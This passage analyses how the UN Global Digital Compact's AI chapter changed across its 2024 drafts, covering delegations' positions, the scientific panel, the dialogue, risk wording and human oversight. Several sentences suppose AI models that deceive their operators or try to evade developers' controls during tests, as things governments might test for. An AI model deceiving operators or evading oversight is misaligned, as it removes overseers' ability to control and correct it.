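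The EU made the clearest request on risk. It wanted the principles and objectives to include a "balanced, technology-neutral, and risk-based approach" to AI, a phrase missing from the zero draft. It listed risks to human rights, consumers, health, critical infrastructure and children, as well as racial and other biases. Critical infrastructure is the item nearest to large-scale harm. The EU thought other forums had already made progress on defining AI, assessing risks and reporting incidents, and might be better placed to do some of the proposed work. On 17 April, it was open to discussing options for a scientific panel.

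The United Kingdom was more guarded. It wanted evidence and "substantive discussion" before the UN set up permanent bodies such as the panel and the dialogue, and it doubted that the UN should pursue common definitions and standards. In the transcript, it does not mention the AI safety summits or institutes, even though it had hosted the first summit and the co-facilitators had written both into paragraph 49(b) of the draft. The delegate was reading a shortened statement, so the full version may have covered them.

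Canada strongly supported the reference to UNESCO's recommendation. It was "deeply concerned" about the number and size of the new institutions, and it thought references to "AI safety and standards" needed clarification. The request for clarification was reasonable, because the zero draft mixed the Bletchley Declaration's narrow sense of safety with the much broader one in resolution 78/265 and defined neither.

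Costa Rica welcomed the panel, the dialogue, the fund and the human rights advisory service, but raised the more basic question of where governments would make the decisions that the panel and the dialogue were supposed to inform. The draft did not specify where. If the panel had warned of a dangerous model, governments could have discussed it at the next annual dialogue, but neither body could have asked a developer to stop. Costa Rica wanted a specific body to deal with research and development of technologies such as AI. This proposal followed from its argument in February that governments should decide together whether to develop some of these technologies.

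The United States praised the draft's overall approach and was open to exploring the human rights service. It wanted the Compact to build on resolution 78/265 by emphasising AI's uses for development. It said any recommendations for UN governance of AI needed "rigorous analysis" and should not duplicate existing work.

The remaining delegations with something to say about AI or the new bodies were mostly brief:

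| Delegation | On new bodies or the UN's role | On AI's risks, rights or uses |
|---|---|---|
| Small states (Singapore speaking, with 55 countries aligned) | Keep the wording open until the advisory body's final report | Reduce risks while using AI for development |
| ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc (Indonesia speaking) | Wanted more explanation of the follow-up proposals | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; peaceful uses; effects on jobs |
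| Francophone countries (Democratic Republic of the Congo speaking) | No position on the AI bodies | More linguistic diversity in AI systems |
| China | The UN as the main channel for AI governance | People-centred AI, with equal access for developing countries |
| Japan | Match tasks to existing institutions before considering new ones | No specific request |
| India | Took note of the scientific panel | No specific request |
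| Switzerland | Analyse the gaps first | Supported the references to human rights |
| Australia | Wait for the advisory body's final report | Stronger wording on human rights law |
| Mexico | Discuss the new bodies in detail | More detail and ambition on governing emerging technologies |
| Armenia | Welcomed a central role for the UN | AI under human control; "unprecedented risks", including military ones |
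| Holy See | New initiatives only if they strengthen existing ones | Stronger provisions on AI's social effects and on peace and security |
| Romania | Policies matter more than new structures | Prevent abuse and misuse of technology |

None of the delegations in the transcript objected to the sentence about unknown risks, and none mentioned early warning. They disagreed mainly about which institutions the UN needed, who would pay for them, and whether to wait for the advisory body. Only Armenia described AI's risks as unprecedented. Russia, the firmest opponent of new AI bodies in February, is not among the speakers.

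### Submissions from rights, internet and industry groups

Human rights groups treated the panel's work on risk as compatible with their own. The most detailed response on AI, Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), supported UN assessments of AI risk and asked for the panel to focus on monitoring risks. It also asked for reports at least once a year, rather than every six months, to allow more careful analysis.

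Global Partners Digital also drew the lesson from the IPCC that when a scientific body makes decisions by consensus, governments can press it to soften or remove findings they dislike. The submission therefore recommended that the panel report disagreements openly. Experts are most likely to disagree about a danger when it is new, so a panel that had to wait for consensus might issue its warning too late.

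The group had more serious doubts about the dialogue. It thought a meeting for exchanging views should not also set standards, and wanted to move that work to a body like the proposed advisory service, under the UN's human rights office. This would have separated the two halves of the summit clause. Human rights officials know the law on discrimination and privacy but have no particular expertise in testing whether a model can deceive its operators. Moving the work there could have given the standards a firmer legal basis but weakened their connection with the safety institutes.

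Global Partners Digital also asked for three additions:

- The UN should assess the human rights impact of any new body before creating it.
- Governments should prohibit AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, such as those that infer people's emotions from biometric data or give citizens social scores.
- Where the draft referred to mitigating AI's risks, governments should also commit to preventing them and to remedying harm that had already occurred.

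The prohibition would have gone beyond resolution 78/265, which rejects such systems in general terms without naming any. The wording on prevention would have applied equally to a biased system and a catastrophic one.

The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024) reviewed the draft clause by clause. The society marked paragraph 43 as a concern but kept both the sentence about unknown risks and the commitment to UNESCO's recommendation. It proposed replacing "emerging technologies" with "Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies" because the whole chapter was about AI. The reason was editorial, but the change would have made governments recognise unknown risks to humanity from AI specifically. The society also worried that the panel's work on AI definitions could spread to the internet's infrastructure, and wanted the clause to rule this out.

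Gurumurthy and colleagues, of the Indian organisation IT for Change, assessed the draft from an economic justice perspective in a commentary for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. They called the panel "timely" as an early warning system and considered the advisory service constructive. They faulted the draft for not committing states to regulate companies' compliance with human rights, including when companies cause harm abroad. That gap also affects safety, because a few countries host nearly all the developers of frontier models and people elsewhere have to rely on those countries' laws.

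Rights groups had already objected that resolution 78/265 excluded military AI. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI*, they said they were "deeply concerned" by how it separated military from non-military systems. The zero draft made the same division in its clause on the summits.

At the online session for stakeholders on 24 April, CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, supported coordination between national AI frameworks but warned against "a new bureaucracy". It also said that countries disagreed about what "safety" meant. Its example came from the draft's provisions on harmful online content, so it was not objecting to tests of AI models. Canada, however, had found the same ambiguity in the AI chapter.

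### The United States paper

The strongest opposition became public on 25 April, when Lynch reported on a confidential paper that the United States had circulated to other governments at the UN. The paper responded to the advisory body's recommendations, but its conclusion applied equally to the zero draft: "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature". According to the paper, governments first had to agree on what existing UN agencies could not do.

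The public knows the paper only through the Devex article, whose quotations may not be exact, because Lynch drops the word "international" from two quotations of the zero draft. Small differences like these would not change the American position, which appears in several passages.

The paper contained four main objections:

1. **The UN's place.** The United States accepted that the UN had a "unique role" in building consensus on AI but did not think it should be at the centre of governments' work on the subject. In paragraph 47 of the zero draft, governments would have recognised "the central role of the UN in supporting international AI governance".
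2. **The mandate.** Resolution 78/265 "should not be misconstrued as identifying gaps" that new UN agencies had to fill. Milambo had cited that resolution on 5 April as a source for the AI chapter.
3. **The panel.** Experts might struggle to reach consensus on technical questions, which could make the panel counterproductive.
4. **Duplication.** A UN forum on AI governance could repeat the work of the World Summit on the Information Society and the Internet Governance Forum.

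Paragraph 49(a) of the zero draft required independent assessments from the panel but did not require its experts to agree, although paragraph 46 listed scientific consensus as an aim of AI governance. The objection to the panel therefore rests on a requirement that the draft did not contain. The panel could have published a range of views, as Global Partners Digital had recommended a week or so earlier. The American concern would be stronger if governments had to approve the findings line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, but the co-facilitators had left such rules for later.

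The case for relying on existing agencies was stronger for AI's uses in particular fields than for the risks of general-purpose models. The paper suggested that the Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI's uses in food security and that the World Meteorological Organization could do the same for weather forecasting, and each agency knows its field. But a general-purpose model may have dangerous abilities that fall outside every agency's field, so someone has to examine the model itself. The American government plainly saw this need at home, since it had set up its own AI safety institute for such work. The paper's argument was about whether the UN should have a comparable role.

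In the passages Lynch quotes, the United States does not dispute that advanced AI is dangerous, nor does it ask for the removal of the sentence on unknown risks or object to human rights wording. It also kept some room to negotiate. Ambassador Lu told Devex that his government was "actively reviewing the proposals on AI governance" to make sure they strengthened existing UN bodies.

Some UN agencies shared Washington's doubts about new institutions. UN-based diplomatic sources described a "turf war" between the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which argued that they already did much of what Gill proposed. Governments also disagreed more broadly about who should govern technology. The United States and its allies favoured arrangements in which companies, engineers and civil society take part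 alongside governments, while China wanted a process driven by member states and run mainly through the UN. A scientific panel of independent experts did not clearly match either model, but governments would decide its terms of reference, so both camps had reason to examine the details.

### The first reading

The co-facilitators had planned to go through the text with delegations on 12 April and on 2 and 3 May, but the G77 asked for more time to consult capitals and agree on a common position. By 17 April the start had moved to 2 May, according to UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of slides from a UN commission meeting in Geneva.

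There is little public evidence of what each delegation asked for in that reading, but the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) shows how much they asked for in total. In it, Uganda's delegate thanked the co-facilitators on 16 May for cutting the text "from more than 70 pages to 13 pages". The zero draft had also been 13 pages long, so delegations had added more than 57 pages of proposals in about six weeks, and the co-facilitators had to decide which to keep.

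## The revisions of May and June 2024

Eneström and Milambo issued their first revision (Rev 1) on 15 May and their second (Rev 2) on 26 June. In both drafts they kept the scientific panel, a yearly meeting on AI and the sentence on unknown risks. They also added a risk-based approach and more references to human oversight. But by the end of June they had removed early warning, the AI safety institutes and the safety summits from the AI chapter, and rewritten a key sentence on AI risk so that it no longer mentioned whole societies.

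Most of these changes have no known sponsor. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) and its later list of Rev 2 changes link none of them to a delegation.

### Risk wording in Rev 1

In Rev 1, the co-facilitators moved the sentence about new risks for humanity from the start of the AI chapter to paragraph 3, in the preamble, and changed "yet unknown" to "not yet fully known". A preamble guides how governments interpret everything that follows, so the move extended the sentence's influence beyond the AI chapter. It also separated the sentence from the clauses on the panel.

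In the next sentence of Rev 1, the co-facilitators had governments recognise "our shared responsibility to anticipate and mitigate risks". They would also govern technology in ways that put people at the centre and "enable the full enjoyment of human rights". Recognising a responsibility is weaker than making a commitment, but the zero draft's sentence on unknown risks contained no call for action. "Anticipate" is more demanding than "mitigate" because it means preparing for a danger before anyone has seen it. A government could, for example, pay for tests of whether AI models can evade their developers' controls before any model has done so.

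Paragraph 47, which now opened the AI chapter, introduced "a balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to governing new and emerging technologies. The EU had asked on 5 April for a "balanced, technology-neutral, and risk-based approach" to AI. That request predates the draft and shares two of its three adjectives, so it plausibly influenced the wording. But the United States had also asked for a risk-based approach in 2023, and no source shows which government secured the phrase.

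The co-facilitators left out the adjective "technology-neutral", which could have mattered for frontier AI. Technology-neutral rules apply to a harm whatever technology causes it, so a government could have cited the word against special rules for the most capable models. But paragraph 47 covers emerging technologies in general, so it does not single out AI for risk assessment either.

The co-facilitators also weakened the pledge to "adhere" to UNESCO's ethics recommendation. Governments would instead pursue AI's benefits and reduce its risks in full respect of international law and of "voluntary instruments" such as the recommendation. The word "voluntary" made it easier for a government to treat the recommendation as optional.

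### The panel and the contact group in Rev 1

Rev 1 removed the panel's six-month deadline and its early warning role. The panel would "issue reports" at no stated interval, although Global Partners Digital had asked for at least one a year. It could still have published a warning, but without a mandate to do so, its members would have been more exposed to complaints that they had exceeded their role.

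The co-facilitators were evidently comfortable with early warning in other fields. Under the data chapter, governments would still build systems to support "disaster early-warning", which usually means alerts about events such as floods and storms.

The panel's subject expanded from AI to "AI and Emerging Technologies". The wider scope matched the preamble's broad language about risk, but a small group of experts would have had to divide its time between AI and other technologies that governments considered emerging.

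The panel also gained the task of contributing to common assessment methods, definitions and classifications of AI, and "mitigation measures". The work on mitigation would have meant that if its experts concluded that a type of model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could also have compared possible remedies, such as removing certain material from the training data, blocking some requests or limiting who can use the model. The clause did not require governments or companies to adopt any of these measures.

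The co-facilitators replaced the zero draft's dialogue with a proposed "International Contact Group on AI Governance". In diplomacy, a contact group is usually a small, informal set of governments that work together on one problem. This one would have consisted of "expert representatives of government responsible for AI safety and governance", meeting once a year alongside larger UN conferences. The co-facilitators did not specify how many countries could join.

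The contact group was for officials only, unlike the zero draft's dialogue. Outsiders would have supported the group through other events, including AI for Good, a yearly summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The co-facilitators also dropped the task of promoting standards from the AI safety summits.

Even so, the contact group was the proposal most clearly devoted to safety in any of the first three drafts. Its members would have discussed "risk management and safety frameworks" and promoted good practice on AI safety that complied with human rights law. Officials from a country with a safety institute could have explained to other countries' officials how they tested a model's safeguards and where those safeguards failed. Such an exchange is easier among specialists than in a meeting where ambassadors read three-minute statements.

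The contact group may also have been a response to complaints about cost. In April, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had questioned the need for new UN institutions, and a group that met in the margins of existing conferences would have been cheaper than a separate event. But no source gives the co-facilitators' reason or names a delegation that asked for a contact group.

### Delegations' requests between the two drafts

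The G77 and China responded to Rev 1 on 16 May, when the co-facilitators presented it, one day after the draft came out. The group welcomed the shorter text, said the co-facilitators had managed the cuts "without much alteration of the substance", and wanted more time to check whether its main objectives were there. It did not comment on the panel, the contact group or AI risk. Such an early response was more a courtesy than a considered judgement, so it does not show that the bloc was content to lose early warning.

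China's requests went well beyond AI. Lynch (2024) reported on 21 May, in *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet*, that Chinese diplomats were promoting national sovereignty and security online, seeking access to advanced Western technology and trying to reduce human rights protections for civil society. He relied on internal negotiating documents, which probably contain requests on the zero draft because delegations did not begin reading Rev 1 until June.

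Governments were due to discuss Rev 1 on 6 and 7 June and again on 20 and 21 June, according to *Update on negotiations for the Global Digital Compact* (2024) by AUDRi, an alliance that campaigns for digital rights. The co-facilitators also reserved 3 July for further talks, as they explained in a letter that Lucien (2024) forwarded to an ICANN mailing list.

The clearest record of written proposals from June concerns the internet. On 10 June, China and the G77 proposed reviving "enhanced cooperation", a term from the World Summit on the Information Society that many developing countries use to argue for a larger government role in running the internet. The co-facilitators left it out of Rev 2. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in June 2024* (2024), from the organisation that manages Germany's .de domain, called such proposals "irritating" and welcomed the omission.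 Even the largest negotiating bloc could fail to get its wording into a draft, so a group's size is poor evidence that it was behind a particular change.

Companies and campaigners had less chance to influence the text. At a session for them on 21 June, five days before Rev 2 came out, CCIA complained that not all stakeholders had been able to see the "imminent" new draft. Those who had not were still commenting on a text from mid-May.

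### From anticipating risks to identifying them

In Rev 2, the co-facilitators kept the sentence on unknown risks word for word but rewrote the next one so that governments would recognise "the need to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology". The change from "anticipate" to "identify" weakens the commitment, because a government can wait for signs of a danger before identifying it. The loss of "shared responsibility" may be just as important, because governments that only recognise a need can each leave it to the others to meet.

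The co-facilitators kept the idea of looking ahead by adding "anticipating" to principle 8(l), under which international cooperation "must be capable of" identifying, anticipating, assessing and monitoring emerging technologies. Surasky (2024) notes this addition in *The Global Digital Compact*. It makes anticipation an ability that governments should have together, but the preamble no longer makes using it part of their responsibility.

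Human oversight became more prominent in Rev 2. Rev 1 had mentioned it once, in a principle on the responsible use of technology. Rev 2 mentions it in that principle, in the preamble and in a new paragraph 53(d), under which governments would promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight of AI systems". Several delegations had asked for something similar, including Latvia for the Baltic states in February and Armenia in April.

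Human oversight is the part of Rev 2 closest to the problem of losing control over AI, but the co-facilitators did not define it. A bank employee who approves a computer's loan decisions provides a kind of human oversight. Overseeing a highly capable model also requires being able to tell what it is doing and to stop it. A government could claim to have met the wording of 53(d) without checking whether anyone could do either.

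### The panel and the dialogue in Rev 2

Rev 2 again limited the panel's remit to AI. Under paragraph 54(a), the panel would carry out independent "impact and risk assessments", publish every year and have "balanced geographic representation". Rev 2 dropped the panel's work on assessment methods, definitions and mitigation measures. Instead, the panel would help to identify gaps in knowledge and "areas of emerging opportunities and challenges".

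The loss of common methods also weakens the panel, though less obviously than the loss of mitigation measures. Suppose two national institutes test the same model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and only one calls it dangerous. Without a shared method, their results would not be comparable, so the panel could report the disagreement but would struggle to resolve it.

Part of this cut matches doubts that the United Kingdom and the Internet Society had both raised in April about UN work on common definitions. Neither had asked the co-facilitators to stop the panel from working on mitigation, a task that was not in the zero draft.

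Rev 1 would have had governments promote "scientific consensus" on AI, which Rev 2 changed to "scientific understanding", as Digital Watch noted. The change followed a warning by the United States, in its confidential paper, that experts might fail to reach consensus. The new wording made it easier for the panel to publish a minority's concern about a poorly understood danger, which Global Partners Digital had also wanted.

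The contact group stayed in the draft for six weeks, until the co-facilitators replaced it in Rev 2 with an "Annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance" of member states, which would build shared understandings and "emerging best practices". The dialogue clause does not mention safety or risk management, or require participants to know anything about AI safety.

Rev 2 improved on Rev 1 in one respect, by having the panel's reports inform the dialogue. Rev 1 had stated no connection between the panel and the contact group. The change only partly answered Costa Rica's question from April, because governments would have a place to discuss the panel's findings but not to make decisions about them.

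Some smaller changes also affected how much the Compact would have to do with AI risk:

| Subject | Rev 1 | Rev 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The UN's role in governing emerging technologies | "Vital" | "Critical" |
| Training partnerships | Include guidance on AI governance and risk management for public bodies | No mention of that guidance; more access to open AI models, training data and computing power |
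| Investment | AI capacity-building and governance | AI capacity-building |
| Deceptive AI-generated material | Companies to identify and watermark it | Adds safeguards in the training of AI models |
| AI standards | Safety, reliability, sustainability, gender equality and human rights | The same list without gender equality |
| Fund for AI | $100 million at launch in 2025 | No amount; a progress report within 12 months |

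The item on deceptive material is the only one in which the co-facilitators moved towards requirements for how companies build models. It is a request to companies, intended to prevent harms such as hate speech, discrimination and censorship. The technique involved, training a model to refuse certain requests, is also a common defence against the use of models to make weapons.

### The non-military limit

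The zero draft's only military limit was in the clause on the safety summits. Rev 1 dropped that clause and so had no military limit. Surasky pointed out that the phrase "non-military domain" appears four times in Rev 2. Three of these concern cybersecurity. The fourth is in paragraph 49, where governments acknowledge the work already under way on trustworthy AI, but only "in the non-military domain".

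The limit in paragraph 49 applied only to the efforts that governments recognise. The co-facilitators did not repeat it in the next sentence, on assessing the risks of AI, or in the clause creating the panel, so a delegation could still have argued that the panel was free to examine a military system. The co-facilitators largely closed this gap in a later draft by extending the limit to the whole Compact.

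Rev 2 also added international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, to the list of foundations in its preamble. This addition fit poorly with a text that was starting to exclude military matters, and no source explains either change.

### The sentence on assessing AI's risks

The most important change for catastrophic AI risk was in a sentence about what governments should assess. In both drafts it begins "We urgently need to inclusively assess and address", but the two versions then differ:

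| | Rev 1, paragraph 48 | Rev 2, paragraph 49 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments assess | "the potential impact and risks of AI systems" | "the potential impact, opportunities and risks of AI systems" |
| Who or what is affected | "all societies and individuals" | "sustainable development and the wellbeing and rights of individuals" |

Rev 1 includes harm to societies in their own right, but under Rev 2 an assessor has to describe such harm as either a setback to development or a loss for individual people. For many disasters this makes no difference. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen that killed a million people, the harm would count both as a loss for each victim and as a severe setback to the country's development.

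A slower kind of harm shows the difference better. Suppose a country's ministries, banks and electricity companies all depend on the same general-purpose model. After several years, their employees no longer know how to overrule it or run the services without it. Nobody has been injured, and the services may work better than before.

Under the wording of Rev 1, an assessor could report directly that this society had lost much of its control over its own institutions. Under Rev 2, the assessor would look first at development, where the figures might be excellent, and then at individuals, most of whom might be content. Both versions cover "potential" effects, so the assessor could warn under either that a failure of the model would cut off power to hospitals. But under Rev 2 the assessor would need a further argument to explain why the loss of control is itself a harm, even if the model never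 fails.

There is a strong case that Rev 2 covers this too. Human rights include the right to life, so anything that could kill large numbers of people is a risk to "the rights of individuals". People also have a right to take part in public affairs, which means little if the officials they elect cannot direct the systems that run the country. "Sustainable development" commonly means meeting today's needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would clearly be incompatible with that.

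Other parts of Rev 2 support this broad reading. Principle 8(c) covers "all human rights" and mentions the right to development, which in UN usage belongs to peoples as well as individuals. The preamble still refers to "risks for humanity". The co-facilitators kept a reference to harm to "societies and individuals" in the section on disinformation, so they do not seem to have objected to collective harm in general. The clause on the panel also assigns it "impact and risk assessments" without restricting what they may cover.

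Catastrophic risk therefore remained within the Compact, but the change made large-scale harm less conspicuous in the one sentence where governments declared an urgent need to assess AI. Experts with limited time tend to begin with the subjects their mandate names, and Rev 2 named development, wellbeing and rights. But the new wording also gives assessors something to measure. They can investigate whether people's health has declined or courts have found violations, whereas "impact" on a society could mean almost anything.

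The co-facilitators made a similar change in the chapter on human rights. In Rev 1, governments would have applied human rights law so that users "are protected from harm, bias and all forms of discrimination". Rev 2 replaced "harm" and "bias" with "violations" and "abuses", which human rights lawyers use for wrongs by states and by others such as companies. "Harm" was the broader word, because a faulty AI system can harm a person without anyone having violated their rights.

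In both places, the co-facilitators replaced a more general description of harm with rights terms. This is the best evidence in these drafts of human-rights language displacing risk language, but it is limited, because they also added "human oversight" and kept the risk-based approach in the same revision. The mention of development in the assessment sentence could equally have come from the many delegations that wanted more emphasis on development.

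### The European Union's response to Rev 2

The co-facilitators' new rights wording did not satisfy the EU. On 1 July, Ambassador Stavros Lambrinidis told the other delegations that the EU regretted "the weakening of the human rights references" in Rev 2. His example, in the European Union's *EU Statement* (2024), was the UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service. Rev 1 would have had governments support the Secretary-General's call for the service, while Rev 2 would have them only "take note" of the UN human rights office's efforts to set it up. In UN practice, taking note expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

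A comparison of the drafts supports much of the complaint. In Rev 1, companies were to "respect and apply human rights law and principles", and governments were to reduce the risks of information manipulation "in a manner consistent with human rights". Rev 2 dropped "apply" from the request to companies and required the measures against manipulation to be consistent only with "international law". But the co-facilitators also strengthened a commitment on safeguards by adding "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms", which would help people harmed by an AI system obtain redress.

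Lambrinidis said the EU was still analysing the text. He cautiously welcomed the new wording on UN bodies and looked forward to discussing the panel, which he called by its Rev 1 name, the panel "on AI and emerging technologies". He did not mention the contact group, early warning or the assessment sentence. The EU remained unconvinced by the AI fund, which it thought would divert scarce money from existing programmes.

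His most dramatic warning was that technology without legal guardrails, values or the involvement of the people it affects could lead to "a very dark future". He was speaking about technology in general and did not ask for measures aimed at the most capable AI models.

### Resolution 78/311

On the day Lambrinidis spoke, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, its second on AI. China had led the work on it, as the United States had on resolution 78/265 in March. The two are easy to confuse because each government co-sponsored the other's text. Bloomberg (2024), which reported the US co-sponsorship, called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic".

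The UN record confirms China's role. The draft of 25 June, *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (UN General Assembly, 2024), lists 28 sponsors, including China but not the United States. More governments joined before adoption, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, put the final number at over 140, according to *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024). The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN library record.

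The initial sponsors also included Uganda, which spoke for the G77 and China, and Zambia, whose ambassador, Milambo, was writing the Compact with Eneström. Zambia's sponsorship shows that its government supported the resolution, but not that Milambo used his position as co-facilitator to bring Chinese wording into Rev 2.

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) concerns "capacity-building", the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, technology and institutions they lack. Governments resolved to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. They encouraged one another to share knowledge, train workers, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase meaning that companies do not have to give their technology away.

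The Chinese resolution says little about risk. Governments recognised that improper or malicious AI "could pose potential risks and challenges" but did not specify them. They also agreed to consider both the risks and benefits of open-source AI and to counter algorithmic bias. The resolution did not repeat the American one's requests for incident reporting and testing before release. Both resolutions exclude military uses, and the Chinese one states that it "does not touch" them.

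Fu seemed to put more emphasis on danger than the resolution does. According to Lederer, he told reporters that countries needed "to reduce the dangers and the risks posed by the development of AI". He was discussing military AI and went on to mention the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, so his remark is weak evidence of Chinese support for action on civilian frontier models.

Fu also criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. He said the American measures did not foster the "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI that governments call for in the resolution. The United States had supported that wording but apparently did not accept his interpretation of it.

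China wanted to emphasise the UN's central role in governing AI, which the United States had resisted in April. The co-facilitators had already replaced "central" in the Compact with "vital" and then "critical", and the adopted text gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" only in international development cooperation.

In paragraph 14 of the resolution, governments also looked forward to the final report of the Secretary-General's AI advisory body and to the discussions "on capacity-building related to artificial intelligence" in the Compact. They asked Guterres to report at the Assembly's eightieth session, beginning in September 2025, on the particular difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity.

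## From the July draft to adoption in September 2024

The co-facilitators made their last large changes to the AI chapter in the third revision (Rev 3), dated 11 July 2024. They kept the scientific panel and the warning about unknown risks, but limited the whole Compact to civilian technology and left most details of the panel to later talks. Governments objected to this draft and to the fourth revision (Rev 4) in August. The objections whose content is known mostly concern internet governance, sanctions and national sovereignty. No source records a government asking for weaker wording on the dangers of AI.

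### The non-military limit

In Rev 2, the phrase "non-military domain" applied only to cybersecurity and to existing work on trustworthy AI. Paragraph 4 of the United Nations draft of 11 July extended it to every objective, principle, commitment and action in the Compact. Those commitments include creating a scientific panel, so a delegation could no longer easily argue that the panel was free to study military AI.

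The co-facilitators did not define the phrase. In the mailing-list thread that Alexander (2024) started in August, Kiki Fong Lim asked whether the military domain included national security, military intelligence or action against civilians during unrest. Anna Karakhanyan, of Armenia's internet registry, raised the question again on 13 September about the text dated a week earlier. The definition matters for frontier AI because many of the agencies most interested in the technology are not armies. If a civilian intelligence service used a general-purpose model to find flaws in foreign software, governments could disagree about whether that was a military use or a proper subject for the panel.

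It is not known who asked for the wider limit. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) reports that states clashed over the military use of technology, without naming them. The United States and China had each led a General Assembly resolution that excluded military AI, so the co-facilitators could extend the phrase without siding with either.

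They also made two related cuts. They removed international humanitarian law from the list of the Compact's foundations two weeks after adding it, a change that Surasky found concerning. They also removed Rev 2's warning in paragraph 32 that manipulated information could "amplify risks for international peace and security". That warning was about disinformation, not powerful AI models, but it had linked the Compact to the UN's security work, since the UN Charter uses "international peace and security" to describe the Security Council's responsibility.

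### Safety standards and the panel

In earlier drafts, governments would have used international governance to bring their safety standards and risk management closer together. Under paragraph 54(b) of Rev 3, they would instead support compatible approaches to AI governance "through sharing best practices and promoting common understanding".

If one country required developers to report any model that tries to evade oversight during tests, and its neighbour did not, the earlier wording would have given them a reason to agree on a common rule. Under 54(b), the first country could explain its rule at a conference, and both could claim to have kept their promise without changing their rules.

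In paragraph 57 of the draft, governments still called on standards organisations to develop compatible AI standards that uphold "safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". These organisations rely heavily on engineers from companies and could do the technical work without a government mandate. But Rev 3 no longer gave governments the task of making their own safety rules compatible.

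Rev 3 also changed the panel's purpose, from conducting annual impact and risk assessments to promoting scientific understanding "through evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", with no schedule. Risk assessment became one of three methods for reaching a broader goal, and the panel lost its task of helping to identify gaps in knowledge. That task suited frontier AI because much of the concern about advanced models is about abilities nobody has yet measured.

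The missing schedule could help or hurt. The panel would be free to publish quickly if a new model showed a dangerous ability, but governments that disliked its work could also let years pass between reports. The co-facilitators left the matter to the diplomats who would negotiate the panel's terms of reference. Other changes in Rev 3 also postponed decisions or lowered expectations:

| Subject | Rev 2 | Rev 3 |
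|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the dialogue on AI | Every year | Not stated |
| Purpose of the dialogue | Shared understandings and emerging best practices | Not stated |
| Setting of the dialogue | Alongside UN conferences and the AI for Good summit | Alongside UN conferences |
| What later talks on both bodies would settle | Composition, functioning and review | Establishment and functioning |
| The UN's role | "Critical" | "Important" |
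| Money for AI skills in poorer countries | A global fund, with a progress report within 12 months | An invitation to the Secretary-General to develop financing options |

Surasky judged that each change to the clauses on the panel and the dialogue removed precision or scope. That is a fair description of the text. But in April, the United States had called any new UN panel premature, and several other governments had wanted more analysis first. These governments could accept a panel with few agreed features more easily than one with a fixed task and timetable, and supporters could try to restore the details later.

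### Gains in Rev 3

The clearest gain is in principle 8(i), under which governments would take a responsible, accountable and transparent approach to the whole life cycle of a technology, "with effective human oversight". The principle lists 11 stages, from "pre-design" to decommissioning, including evaluation and testing. The same list appears in resolution 78/265, the American-led resolution of March 2024. Surasky called it incredible that Rev 3 cited neither of the Assembly's AI resolutions, but the co-facilitators had evidently borrowed from one of them.

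Evaluation and testing are the stages when a developer can learn, before public release, that a model would help someone make a weapon. The principle does not require such tests, but it affects how governments might read other clauses, because paragraph 25(a) asks companies to conduct human rights due diligence and impact assessments "throughout the technology life cycle". A company that examined its model only after release would have trouble showing it had covered the whole cycle.

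Rev 3 also applies the risk-based approach to AI by name, whereas Rev 1 had applied it to new and emerging technologies in general. In paragraph 49, governments say that AI governance should be "balanced, inclusive and risk-based". The co-facilitators dropped "emerging technologies" from the title of the Compact's fifth objective, leaving a chapter only about AI.

Rev 2 had described the dialogue as a meeting of member states, while Rev 3 describes it as "involving governments and all relevant stakeholders". This allowed AI companies and independent researchers to take part, and they know far more about the most advanced models than most foreign ministries do.

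The co-facilitators left the preamble's sentences on unknown risks and human oversight largely as they were in Rev 2. They also kept Rev 2's sentence on assessing AI's effects and did not restore the mention of whole societies.

### The objections of July

Disspain told an ICANN mailing list that delegations had broken silence on Rev 3, 45 minutes after the 16 July deadline for objections (*Blog on the GDC and Internet governance*, 2024). He named the G77, India, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, the "EC" (presumably the European Union) and CANZ, the UN's abbreviation for Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Surasky gives a similar list but omits India, Russia and the United Kingdom. Both lists are open-ended.

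India belongs to the G77, so if Disspain is right, India had concerns that the bloc's objection did not cover. Otherwise, knowing who objected explains little, because the G77 and the EU together include most UN members and had wanted different things from the start.

Rev 3 failed before the end of July, the date given in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024). Disspain's message is from 16 July, and the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact*, dated 19 July, already refers to the broken silence.

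Surasky learned indirectly which paragraphs had drawn the most substantial complaints:

- 26 to 28, on internet governance
- 49 to 56, on AI
- 63 to 72, on how the UN would follow up the Compact

The AI block runs from the risk-based approach to the panel's terms of reference. It also includes the clauses on human rights, developing countries and the UN's role, so a government could have objected to one of these while accepting the wording on risk. Surasky's list is probably incomplete, because it omits paragraph 62, on financing, which the co-facilitators later rewrote.

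He also describes a clash over AI between the United States and China. He says the EU was more willing than either to impose restrictions, and that developing countries wanted to treat AI as a global good. His account fits what these governments had said in public, but he does not name a source for it or connect it to any particular sentence of Rev 3.

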